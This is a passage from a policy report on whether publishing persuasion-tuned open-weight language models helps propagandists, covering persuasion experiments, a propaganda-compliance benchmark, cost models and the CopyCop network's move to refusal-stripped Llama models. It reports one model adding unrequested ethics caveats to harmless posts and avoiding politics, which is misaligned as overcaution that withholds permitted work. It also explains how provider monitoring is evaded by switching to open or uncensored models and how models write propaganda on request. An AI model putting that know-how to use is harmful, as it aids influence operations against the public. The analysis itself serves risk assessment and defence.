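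A persuasion-tuned checkpoint may therefore give a propagandist a real gain in persuasive power or almost none. A developer can find out which by testing whether it persuades people more than the untuned version does.

### Cheaper ways to gain the same points

A gain of two or three points matters less if a propagandist can get it without persuasion tuning, most simply by using a larger model. This table gives the effects of some of the models in the first experiment, none of which had persuasion tuning.

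| Model | Who trained it to hold a conversation | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion weights | The researchers | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | The researchers | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5, 32 billion | The researchers | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | The researchers | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | Its developer, Alibaba | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | The researchers | 8.7 |
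| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Its developer, OpenAI | 8.4 |

The smallest model barely persuaded anyone. Across all the untuned models in the three experiments, each tenfold increase in pre-training computing power was associated with a rise of 1.59 points (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). The small Llama's gain of about three points from the reward model was therefore similar to the rise associated with nearly a hundredfold increase in computing power. But among models that companies had prepared for public use, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), both of which the researchers thought were considerably larger.

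As far as the researchers knew, the two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. This ordinary update to a commercial product had a larger effect than the researchers' reward model had on the open models.

The two rows for the 72-billion-weight Qwen show something similar for open models. The researchers gave most of their open models the same fairly basic conversational training, on 100,000 general-purpose chats, so that they could compare sizes on equal terms. Alibaba's own chat version of that Qwen was 2.4 points more persuasive than the researchers' version, which is about what the reward model added to Llama. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from one pair of models, each tested on different participants. People who download an open model for practical use normally take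 the developer's finished version, so they may already have much of the gain, and a reward model might add less, as happened with the closed models.

Instructions also made the models more persuasive. The researchers compared eight sets, including one that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective set told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, particularly ones the participant was unlikely to know. With these instructions, the models moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points with the simple instructions. The 2.29-point difference is almost the same as the reward model's contribution, and anyone who can write a prompt can get it for free. Two approaches that political campaigners use, appealing to a person's moral values and listening at length before arguing, did worse than the simple instructions.

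Personal information added little persuasive power. The researchers tried putting a participant's opinions in the instructions, including personal details in the training conversations, and giving those details to the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one. These experiments give little support to the fear that a campaign with enough data about you could find the one message that would persuade you.

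The gains add up to some extent. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose combination of language model, tuning, instructions and personal information should have been most persuasive. In those conversations, opinion moved by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed, it moved by 26.1 points. So a propagandist with a good model and good instructions might still want the tuning.

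### More claims, less accuracy

The instruction to use facts probably worked because it led the models to make more checkable claims. Under it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness between all the conditions they tested.

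The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. When the reward model selected the replies, the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about a third of a point out of 2.32. Unless each extra claim added far more for these models, the reward model must also have selected replies that were better in some other way, perhaps with more relevant claims or clearer wording.

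A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 per cent did. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The instruction to use facts lowered accuracy much more, with the March 2025 GPT-4o falling from 78 per cent accurate claims under other instructions to 62 per cent. That version's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice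 the overall average of 16 per cent.

To test whether the false claims caused the persuasion, the researchers told the large Llama to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. People who talked to it changed their views slightly less than people who talked to a version with the ordinary instruction to use facts (by 0.73 points, which chance could explain). But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about how persuasive a model would be if it lied freely.

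Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, more false claims were not associated with more persuasion. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the errors may be a side effect of quantity, because a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material.

In the bunking experiments, by contrast, a rule against lying cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by more than half. The difference may be due to the topics. A model arguing about whether to raise fuel taxes can do well without lying because there are true and relevant facts on both sides, but a model arguing that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals has far fewer honest arguments to use. The loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on political issues may therefore poorly predict what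 happens when someone tunes a model to spread a falsehood.

A few more errors matter a great deal to a health charity or a fact-checking group, though they may not matter to a propagandist. The reward model chose replies for their expected effect on opinion, and its score did not penalise false claims. A group that tuned its chatbot in the same way could convince more people but also misinform them more often. It would have to measure accuracy separately or include it in the score.

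### Conversations and written messages

The tuning experiments tested conversations, but most fake news is text that readers can't reply to. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read an argument of about 200 words by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. Messages from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversations with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more than the messages did. For GPT-4.5, messages moved opinion by 6.9 points, and conversations by 3.6 points more.

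Conversation was clearly more persuasive, but a message that takes about a minute to read had two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. The messages were also at a slight disadvantage, because the models wrote them without the instruction that had worked well in conversation, which was to concentrate on facts. Outside a paid experiment, the time difference could be decisive, and AISI considers it unclear how many people would choose to have such conversations.

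The advantage of conversation also seems to fade. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, and this table shows how much of GPT-4o's effects remained.

| | Immediately afterwards (points) | One month later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Written message | 6.1 | 3.0 |

The paper's main text emphasises that the conversations had a lasting effect, 36 per cent of which remained after a month. In a second set of conversations, on a wider range of issues, 42 per cent remained. But about half the effect of the written message also remained, so the two effects were almost equal by then. The gap is unlikely to have narrowed by chance (p = 0.019), though the later estimates are less precise, and conversation could still have been ahead by a point or more.

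The follow-up covered only GPT-4o without persuasion tuning, so the experiments don't show how long the reward model's extra 2.32 points last. If those points faded at the same rate as the rest of the effect, less than one would be left after a month, but they could fade faster or slower.

Model size seems to matter less for written messages than for conversations. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested 720 messages from 24 models, covering ten American political issues, on 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose with model size, but with sharply diminishing returns, so the largest models of the time were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. Even then, a propagandist who wanted short political messages would have gained little by using a leading closed model instead of a modest open one.

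Neither experiment tested whether persuasion tuning improves written text such as articles. The reward model learned from conversations, where a good reply answers the last thing the other person said. An article has to persuade readers whose objections the writer never hears. Someone could use a reward model to choose the best of 12 articles in the same way, but the gain might be larger or smaller than 2.32 points.

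### Learning from likes

The closest attempt to tune models for written persuasion is *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024), which used companies' social media posts instead of paying participants. A company often posts much the same message several times in different words, and one version gets many more likes than another.

Singh and colleagues, who work at Adobe, collected 180 million tweets from company accounts. From these they picked nearly 1.6 million pairs of tweets, each pair posted by the same account within 45 days, with similar content but very different numbers of likes. They then trained small models to turn the less popular tweet into the more popular one, and found that machine-written explanations of why one tweet had done better improved the results further. They report that their small models outperformed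 models 13 to 100 times larger, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The skill also carried over to other kinds of text, such as web pages and debates.

This result looks like the opposite of Hackenburg's, since fine-tuning worked here and the improvement was in the model's own weights. The training data may partly explain the difference. Each pair of tweets had the same sender and much the same message, so the model could learn what separated a successful version from an unsuccessful one. The Llama models that imitated conversations were trained only on successful ones, without failed conversations about the same issue with similar people for comparison.

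But the two studies also measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions before and after trying to persuade them. Singh and colleagues used likes to identify the more persuasive tweets, then tested their models by comparing the output with those tweets and by asking language models and people to judge it. A like may mean someone found a post funny or already agreed with it. Most people who see a company's tweets probably follow the company, so they are a friendlier audience than the people a propagandist would need to win over. Some of the difference in likes between two tweets must also be luck, although the researchers checked that the time between them did not explain it.

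If a model like this were published, everyone who downloaded it would get the improvement without needing a reward model or experiments on people. They would be able to generate more popular posts, which could help a propaganda account attract attention. That is useful in itself, but a post's popularity is weak evidence that it changes what readers believe.

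## What does a published checkpoint add to what an attacker already has?

A published checkpoint that changes more minds than the model it was tuned from helps a propagandist only if nothing else does the same job for about the same money. In mid-2026, most leading models would write posts for a state propaganda campaign at least some of the time, through an ordinary online service, without anyone downloading or altering their weights. One more checkpoint therefore adds little to the supply of propaganda text. It could make each post more persuasive, though, and it would matter more if closed models became better at refusing.

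### Six steps for assessing a release

In computer security, threat modelling means writing down who might attack a system, how they would do it and what already stands in their way. Kapoor and colleagues adapted the practice to open models. Anyone who wants to show that an open model creates a new risk should, in their view, take six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
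2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt to anything new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against this list. Only one, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, covered every step. They found the other six insufficient to show that open models had made things worse, but did not call them wrong.

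The people who might misuse a persuasion-tuned checkpoint differ greatly in skill and resources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes four groups. Ordinary users run what they download, skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams can re-engineer the whole system, and well-resourced actors have as much data and computing power as a model developer. A published checkpoint would mostly save time for a state agency in the last group, and would help an activist or fraudster more. But an activist or fraudster probably has few accounts to post from, which limits how much they could do with it.

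Propaganda campaigns were large long before language models could write. To detect them, platform moderators examine the text but also look for groups of accounts that behave alike or belong to the same network. Making the posts more persuasive does not hide such a network. A chatbot that argued with people in private messages might be harder to find this way, and the evidence that tuning makes models more persuasive is also strongest for conversation.

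Showing what a particular checkpoint adds requires a direct comparison. OpenAI made one for biological knowledge before it released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as other leading open models of the time. On that test, at least, the release gave attackers little they could not already download. The nearest equivalent for persuasion is the experiment in which a small Llama model matched GPT-4o, but a closed reward model chose the Llama model's replies.

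How easily defenders can adapt varies a lot between kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the danger of hackers finding flaws in software, because hackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned image models let people with no skill produce them, and documented harm followed. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally impossible to stop the underlying image models from spreading, but that a crackdown on the fine-tuned versions was feasible and warranted.

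A persuasion-tuned checkpoint is also a tailored model that saves its user some work. But an untuned model can already write a fluent misleading post, so tuning removes a smaller obstacle than it did for images. The tuned model also has an honest use. These differences make a ban on distribution harder to justify, but the image example still shows that restricting a tailored model can make sense even when the general one is widely available.

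This assessment could be wrong because opinion shifts in a paid experiment may not carry over to social media, and because outsiders know little about how much misuse closed providers catch. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the method gives no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of release, leaves out the downsides of keeping a model private, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A finding of low marginal risk therefore removes one reason to withhold a checkpoint but does not settle whether to publish it.

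### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement about open models comes from people using different comparisons. A tuned checkpoint is a huge advance over a team of paid writers, but so is any competent language model. Comparing the checkpoint with paid writers therefore measures the effect of language models in general, and is almost no help in judging the effect of publishing one more.

A downloaded checkpoint has the usual advantages of open weights over a closed model, but the user often has to accept a weaker model and either run it or find a company that will.

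The fairest comparison for a release decision is usually the untuned open model that the developers started from, because a propagandist can already download it. Releasing the tuned checkpoint adds only the tuning. In the experiments so far, tuning has added between a quarter of a point, when Llama imitated successful conversations, and about three points, when the reward model selected the small Llama's replies.

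Publishing a persuasion-tuned checkpoint adds very little if an equally persuasive one is already public. There seems to be no public count of these checkpoints, so it is hard to know how often a developer could truthfully make this argument.

A new release can add to the risk of misuse even when attackers already have a close substitute. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company weakens its safeguards to match a rival's. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The brief calls the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

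The same conditions apply to a published checkpoint. A propagandist may never have heard of an obscure tuned model, but a release by a famous laboratory would advertise the idea as well as supply the file. A campaign might also do better with two models than one, using a strong closed model for research and a persuasive open one for wording.

### What models will write when asked

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily current models help with state propaganda. Its claims come from more than 2,100 real information operations, the paper's term for influence operations that one state directs at another. Every week, a monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran and extracts new claims from them. A language model then scores how harmful each claim would be if many people believed it,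 and the benchmark samples 50 of the more harmful ones. The scores leave out claims that an automated fact-check found to be true.

In July 2026 the researchers asked 17 models from eight companies to write social media content supporting these claims. They worded the request in four ways, from a plain instruction to an invented persona with a reason for asking, and never mentioned propaganda or where the claim came from. They counted a model as complying if its post kept the claim at full strength or made it worse. Another language model judged the posts and agreed with human raters 92.3 per cent of the time.

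The researchers reached every model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, so the results show what a propagandist could get without downloading anything. The table lists nine of the 17 models and how often each wrote a post about an uncontroversial fact, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

| Model | Complied with propaganda claims | Made the claim worse | Complied with harmless claims |
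|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 15.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 4.2% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 9.5% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 96% |

Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 and the three Ministral models that Quelle and colleagues tested all have downloadable weights, and each complied more often than any of the eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini line. The narrowest gap was between Llama, which complied with 66.5 per cent of requests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, which complied with 65.7 per cent. Quelle and colleagues do not themselves sort the models into open and closed.

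That near-tie matters more to a propagandist than the averages do. Anthropic's caution doesn't stop someone who can open an account with another company, so the relevant figure is the highest compliance rate among models that write well enough. In July 2026, the model with that rate could easily have been a closed one.

Claude Haiku scored low partly because it tends to avoid writing about politics in general. It often added advice about journalistic ethics even to harmless posts, which the judge counted as weakening them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but in 35.4 per cent of cases it removed most or all of what made the claim harmful. Several Chinese models also avoided well-documented claims critical of China, which suggests that some of their refusals are due to political sensitivity rather than harm. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote only 18 per cent of the posts critical of China, compared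 with 96 per cent of the harmless ones.

Compliance is also not always a failure. Some of the claims are predictions or slanted opinions that a citizen could reasonably ask for help arguing, such as the idea that continued support for Ukraine is futile. But the benchmark probably understates what a determined operator could get, because it used only four fixed wordings, all in English, and models tend to have weaker safeguards in other languages. It also measured only what the models were willing to write, not whether readers would believe it.

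### What changes if closed models refuse

The benchmark suggests that what open weights add depends on whether closed models will write propaganda. If they do so readily, an open model gives an attacker privacy and access that no provider can cut off, but little text they couldn't already get. If they refuse, an open model supplies propaganda that the attacker couldn't get by paying for a closed one.

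In the July 2026 figures, a propagandist needed an average of about 1.6 requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash for each post that kept the claim intact, and 1.3 to Gemma 4. That difference alone would hardly have justified downloading Gemma. If every closed provider's model performed like Claude Haiku 4.5, a propagandist using one would need 11 requests per post, and each request would give the provider another chance to notice the misuse. A cautious model may also refuse certain claims however often someone asks, which the averages don't show.

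How much an open checkpoint helps an attacker therefore depends partly on what other companies do after its release. A checkpoint that adds almost nothing in 2026 could add a good deal in 2028 if closed models have become stricter, and by then its developer could not withdraw it.

Closed models may not become stricter. When instructed to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, while the GPT-5.6 models wrote a post for nearly every propaganda claim, though the two tests differ too much to show a trend. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2 per cent of requests, up from close to 3 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Companies whose models refuse too much will also lose customers who have honest political work to do.

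Persuasion tuning might also change how often a model complies with harmful requests. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's guardrails. A group that tuned a model to debunk could therefore publish a version more willing to write propaganda than the original. The group could check for this before release by running both versions on the same set of claims.

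### The objection from a rising baseline

Comparing each new model with those already available has a weakness, because the available models keep improving. Suppose ten laboratories publish models one after another, each one point more persuasive than the best before it. Each laboratory can truthfully say that its release added only one point. By the end, anyone can download a model ten points more persuasive than the best one available at the start, though nobody decided that a ten-point increase was acceptable.

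Several groups have made this objection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the situation to a frog in slowly heating water and warns that small additions could lead to the release of "an unacceptably dangerous technology". Tse and colleagues apply the warning to successive open-weight releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds that they use inconsistent baselines. Some assume a world without modern AI, while others include the riskiest models already available.

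Williams and colleagues found that in October 2025 at least six large companies referred, openly or by implication, to their competitors' models when judging the risk of their own. They argue that this lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone, and that if one company lowers its safeguards, many others could follow at once. An aviation regulator would be unlikely to relax an airline's safety rules because another airline has had more fatal crashes.

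In a post called *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Krueger objects to judging a model by how much risk it adds to what already exists. He argues that a developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by taking it in smaller steps, and that with ten developers the steps add up ten times as fast. He compares the reasoning to that of a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with poor security and excuses itself because another laboratory is just as careless.

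These critics are right that a series of small comparisons can't show whether the total risk has become too high. But without the comparison, a developer can't know whether withholding a checkpoint protects anyone. The *International AI Safety Report* proposes keeping the comparison but having companies or regulators first decide how much total risk is tolerable, then judge each addition against that limit. Better defences could also keep the total down while models improve. Krueger mentions a cap on how fast developers may add risk, but has not seen anyone propose one.

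For persuasion, a fixed point of comparison is fairly easy to find, because experiments with a control group measure a model's total effect on opinion as well as its lead over another model. A developer could report that a checkpoint moves opinion by nine points in total, two more than the untuned version. The second number shows what this release adds, and anyone following the first over several years would notice a gradual rise. Opinion change in an experiment is not the same as harm, so somebody would still have to decide what level is too high.

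A reader of Krueger's post used a made-up calculation about AI catastrophe to raise a different objection. With three reckless developers, the total risk was 89 per cent, but the third added less than three percentage points because the first two were already likely to cause a catastrophe. Krueger accepted that the original argument had been too simple on this point. Similarly, the first usable model accounts for most of the reduction in the cost of writing propaganda.

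### What a propagandist saves on writing

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) calculates how much money language models could save propagandists. The paper dates from the months after GPT-4 came out, so its prices and its assumptions about models are out of date, but its reasoning still applies.

In Musser's model, a worker asks a language model for short posts, reads each draft and keeps the usable ones. Writing a post by hand costs w/L, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes per hour. Reviewing a draft is faster than writing one by a factor of a, so the labour for each draft costs w/(aL). Generating the draft adds a computing cost, IC. If only a share p of the drafts are usable, the worker has to go through 1/p of them on average to get one good post. AI text with human review is therefore cheaper when

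(w/(aL) + IC) / p < w/L

Computing is so cheap compared with wages that the condition is roughly a > 1/p. If one draft in three is usable, reviewing a draft has to be a little more than three times as fast as writing a post.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian "troll factories", whose employees wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. Across those ranges, a post written by a person costs $0.44 on average. There were no data on how quickly propagandists review machine-written drafts, so Musser used values of *a* from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers deciding whether to accept code suggested by AI, which are weak evidence for an important number. With these inputs, a language model starts to save money when about a quarter of its drafts are usable, though the plausible range is 12 to 51 per cent.

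The following example is this report's own calculation, using Musser's formula, for ten million posts. That number is large but plausible. Musser estimates from data Twitter released between 2018 and 2021 that accounts linked to Serbia posted about 17 million times in total, as did those linked to Saudi Arabia, while those linked to Russia posted about 5 million times. The example sets w/L to $0.44, a to 6 and IC to $0.01, and the usable shares are invented.

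| Who writes the posts | Usable share (p) | Cost per usable post | Cost of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| An older open model, with human review | 0.75 | $0.111 | $1.11 million |
| A newer open model, with human review | 0.81 | $0.103 | $1.03 million |
| An unmonitored closed model, with human review | 0.90 | $0.093 | $0.93 million |

The older open model saves about $3.3 million compared with human writers, close to Musser's own estimate of $3 million for a model with the same usable share. Replacing it with the newer open model saves only about $80,000 more. A model whose drafts were all usable would add less than $280,000 to the older model's savings. The first usable open model therefore matters far more than the next, at least for the cost of writing. Once it is public, a developer who withholds a slightly better one denies a propagandist very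 little in further savings.

If we use the share of InfoOps Bench requests that a model complied with as a rough stand-in for p, and keep everything else the same, a post costs about 11 cents with Gemma 4, 13 cents with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 19 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol. With Claude Opus 5 it costs 63 cents, more than paying a person to write it. So if every closed model behaved like Claude, machine-written propaganda would be cheap because of the existing open models. One more open model would still lower the cost of a post by at most a cent or two.

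However, compliance is only a proxy for usefulness. A worker can skip a refusal faster than a bad draft, so the figure for Claude is too high. A small model that exaggerates every claim may comply every time but produce posts a careful propagandist would throw away.

### What a ready-tuned model would save

Musser also estimated when a propagandist would save money by fine-tuning an open model instead of using a closed one. The example assumes that $600 of fine-tuning makes 85 per cent of the open model's drafts usable, and that the closed model is equally good but its provider catches about one misuse in every thousand outputs. The $600 figure comes from a Stanford project of March 2023 that brought a small model to roughly the level of GPT-3.5 for less than that amount. Under these assumptions, fine-tuning is cheaper for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts, according to the paper's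 sensitivity analysis, or about 250,000, according to an earlier passage.

Someone who could download the tuned model would save the $600 and the trouble of tuning it. For ordinary fine-tuning, a published checkpoint therefore saves hundreds of dollars in a campaign that costs hundreds of thousands. A published chatbot tuned for persuasion with a reward model like the one that worked on Llama could save a propagandist far more, because $600 would not pay for the experiments behind that reward model.

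Training a new model from scratch makes far less sense. Musser assumed it would cost $4.6 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-3, and found that this would be worth paying only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts if a $600 fine-tuned model was available. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government posts 448 million comments a year, but many separate offices write them, and no single office would recover the whole investment. Anyone training a model would also be betting that nobody would release a better open one in the meantime. Musser concludes that even governments have little financial reason to build language models for propaganda, since they can use models that other people have built.

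### What monitoring costs them

The provider of a closed model can look for misuse and close accounts. Musser assumed that a propagandist then loses between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time setting up a new account, which costs $6.84 on average. The total added cost depends on how likely the provider is to catch each output.

If the chance of detection is below about 0.1 per cent, monitoring hardly affects the propagandist's costs. Between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the added costs become noticeable. At some point between 1 and 10 per cent, they cancel out the savings from using AI, and human writers become cheaper. For a model with 75 per cent usable output, Musser puts that point at about 4 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 12 per cent.

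All this assumes that the propagandist has no open model to turn to. If there is one, monitoring can't raise the propagandist's costs by more than the extra cost of using the open model, because beyond that point the propagandist would switch. In the worked example, switching from the closed model to the newer open one would add about $100,000 to the cost of ten million posts, so that is the most monitoring could add. Musser similarly found that even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 if the open model is 90 per cent as reliable as the closed one and both are usable more than half the time. Without an open model, it could add as much as $3.5 million.

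The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a higher figure, $740,000, when p is 0.75 for the closed model and 0.70 for the open one. This doesn't seem to follow from Musser's formula, which gives about $100,000 with the paper's average values. The smaller figures are probably more reliable.

Open models therefore remove most of the financial effect of monitoring closed ones, but most of that reduction came with the first good open model. In the example, raising the usable share of the open model's output from 0.75 to 0.81 lowers the most that monitoring can add to a campaign's costs from about $185,000 to $100,000. Monitoring also lets a provider learn what a campaign is doing and warn others, a benefit that a cost model does not measure. This is impossible when the campaign runs its own model.

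### What 2026 prices change

Cheaper computing makes little difference to the comparison between people and machines. In 2023 OpenAI charged about a quarter of a cent for GPT-4 to write a post of 40 tokens (words or parts of words), and Musser allowed up to ten times as much for someone running a model on their own machines. If computing were free, the three AI options in the example would still cost about $0.81 million, $0.91 million and $0.98 million, because the remaining cost is the reviewer's wages. The order would stay the same and the gaps would narrow only slightly.

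Ending human review would matter far more. Musser thought that most campaigns in 2023 would still need a person to check each post, except where the aim was to bury a subject under comments. A campaign that trusted a 2026 model to post unsupervised would pay only for computing, or $100,000 for ten million posts at the 2023 price of one cent each. A difference of a few points in the usable share would then no longer affect the campaign's labour, but it would change how many bad posts the public saw and perhaps the chance of exposure.

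Cheap computing also makes one kind of persuasion tuning more practical, in which a system generates 12 drafts and uses the one a reward model scores highest. At one cent each, the drafts would cost 12 cents, more than the seven cents of labour needed to review one. If each cost a small fraction of a cent, a propagandist could afford to do this for every post, although nobody has shown that the method works for posts as it did for conversations.

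### What the cost model leaves out

Musser's model covers only the cost of writing. A campaign also needs accounts that look real, ways to keep platforms from closing them, and an audience. Kapoor and colleagues criticise the paper for leaving out these costs, which they think probably exceed the cost of the text, and for not asking whether the posts have any effect. Musser also says that running the accounts may cost more than writing for them. Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents suggesting that Russia budgets hundreds of millions of dollars a year for digital influence operations. Saving $3.3 million on ten million posts is useful but hardly decisive next to a budget of that size.

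The model also assumes that propagandists want to save money, which Musser doubts is always true. An office whose importance depends on the size of its staff may not want to replace them, and many operators may use whatever is easiest. Faked videos, for example, remained a minor part of Russian campaigns for years, although analysts had expected a wave of them after 2018. If convenience matters more than price, a ready-made checkpoint could attract people who would never have tuned a model themselves, even though the tuning was cheap. But an ordinary chatbot account is more convenient still. Some operators do run open models despite the extra effort, including those behind CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites.

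Quality is also missing. Investigators have often recognised influence operations by their copied text and clumsy translations, which language models produce less often. Any fluent model offers that advantage, whether or not it is tuned to persuade. A persuasion-tuned model would add a greater effect on the reader, but p does not measure this, because a post can be usable without changing anyone's mind.

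The reward model increased Llama's effect on opinion by almost a third. If a published checkpoint did the same for posts, and if the effects of posts added up, a propagandist could get the result of ten million ordinary posts from about 7.6 million. By a rough calculation, that would save about $250,000 in writing at the newer open model's price. This is three times the saving from switching from the older open model to the newer one, but less than a tenth of the original saving from using the older model. The larger benefit might be in distribution, since the same effect would take fewer posts and perhaps fewer accounts.

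## What have propagandists done with open and closed models?

Most of the propaganda campaigns that investigators have tied to a particular model used ChatGPT or Claude, which are closed, and a few used downloaded open models. Investigators have not linked any of these campaigns to a published checkpoint tuned for persuasion, but at least two seem to have used checkpoints that other people had tuned to stop refusing requests and then published.

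### CopyCop on commercial models

The most fully documented move from closed to open models is that of CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, very likely runs it. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by Recorded Future, an American company that tracks online threats, describes the network in the spring of 2024. Twelve sites posed as news outlets in the United States, Britain and France. By March they had published more than 19,000 articles, and each site seemed to upload new ones automatically every hour.

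Most of the articles began as real news from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the Russian press. A language model translated or rewrote them and added a political slant. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the operators' instruction to the model, which asked for a conservative stance against the French government's policies. Recorded Future concluded from other leftover text that the model was very likely one of OpenAI's.

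The rewritten news made the sites look like working newspapers, but people had written the stories that spread. On 1 April 2024, a fake London paper reported that Ukraine's president had bought Highgrove House, King Charles's former residence, for £20 million. Several prominent accounts shared it, and one post got more than 250,000 views in a day.

### The move to downloaded models

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that CopyCop was by then very likely running language models on its own servers. The most likely candidates were small, eight-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other people had altered so that they no longer refused requests.

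The evidence for this came from several places. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2024 that Dougan had such servers, and the newspaper and the US Treasury both said that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, was paying for them. In March 2025 a web address linked to Dougan showed the login page of a program for chatting with models on one's own machine. In an interview with French media, Dougan claimed not to rely on commercial services, and the footage showed a script that restarts a program for running models locally. A February 2025 article on the websites also included a sentence in which the model gave January 2023 as the date its knowledge ended.

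Dougan is a poor witness, having denied in 2024 that the sites belonged to a Russian influence operation. But Dougan's word is not the only evidence for the servers, and the case that CopyCop ran its own models is fairly strong, though the evidence for which models it ran is much weaker. Dougan had mentioned an "uncensored" Llama, so the analysts looked for one with a similar knowledge date, found one dated March 2023, and named the two most popular altered versions. Recorded Future acknowledges that models often get their own knowledge dates wrong, and the report refers to Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others.

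At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and that Western models had a Western bias. He also admitted asking TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles to fine-tune Western models on the Russian government's view of events. Recorded Future does not report whether TASS agreed or whether anyone did the tuning.

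### More websites, much the same methods

In 2025, CopyCop set up at least 200 new sites, on top of 94 aimed at Germany's February election, and published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili for the first time. Language models make this kind of expansion easy. But Recorded Future judged that the network's methods had improved only marginally, and it counted the self-hosted models among those improvements. Their main benefit was to make the network harder to disrupt.

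Of the 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own false stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news.

The downloaded models also made embarrassing mistakes. CopyCop's operators wanted each article in a fixed format that a program could process. Sometimes the output was instead a message that the text was unclear and more context was needed, and the network published it as if it were news. Recorded Future blames the altered models, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. That is probably part of the explanation, but the articles from 2024, very likely produced with OpenAI's models, contained leftover text too, so some of the fault lies with people who did not check what they published.

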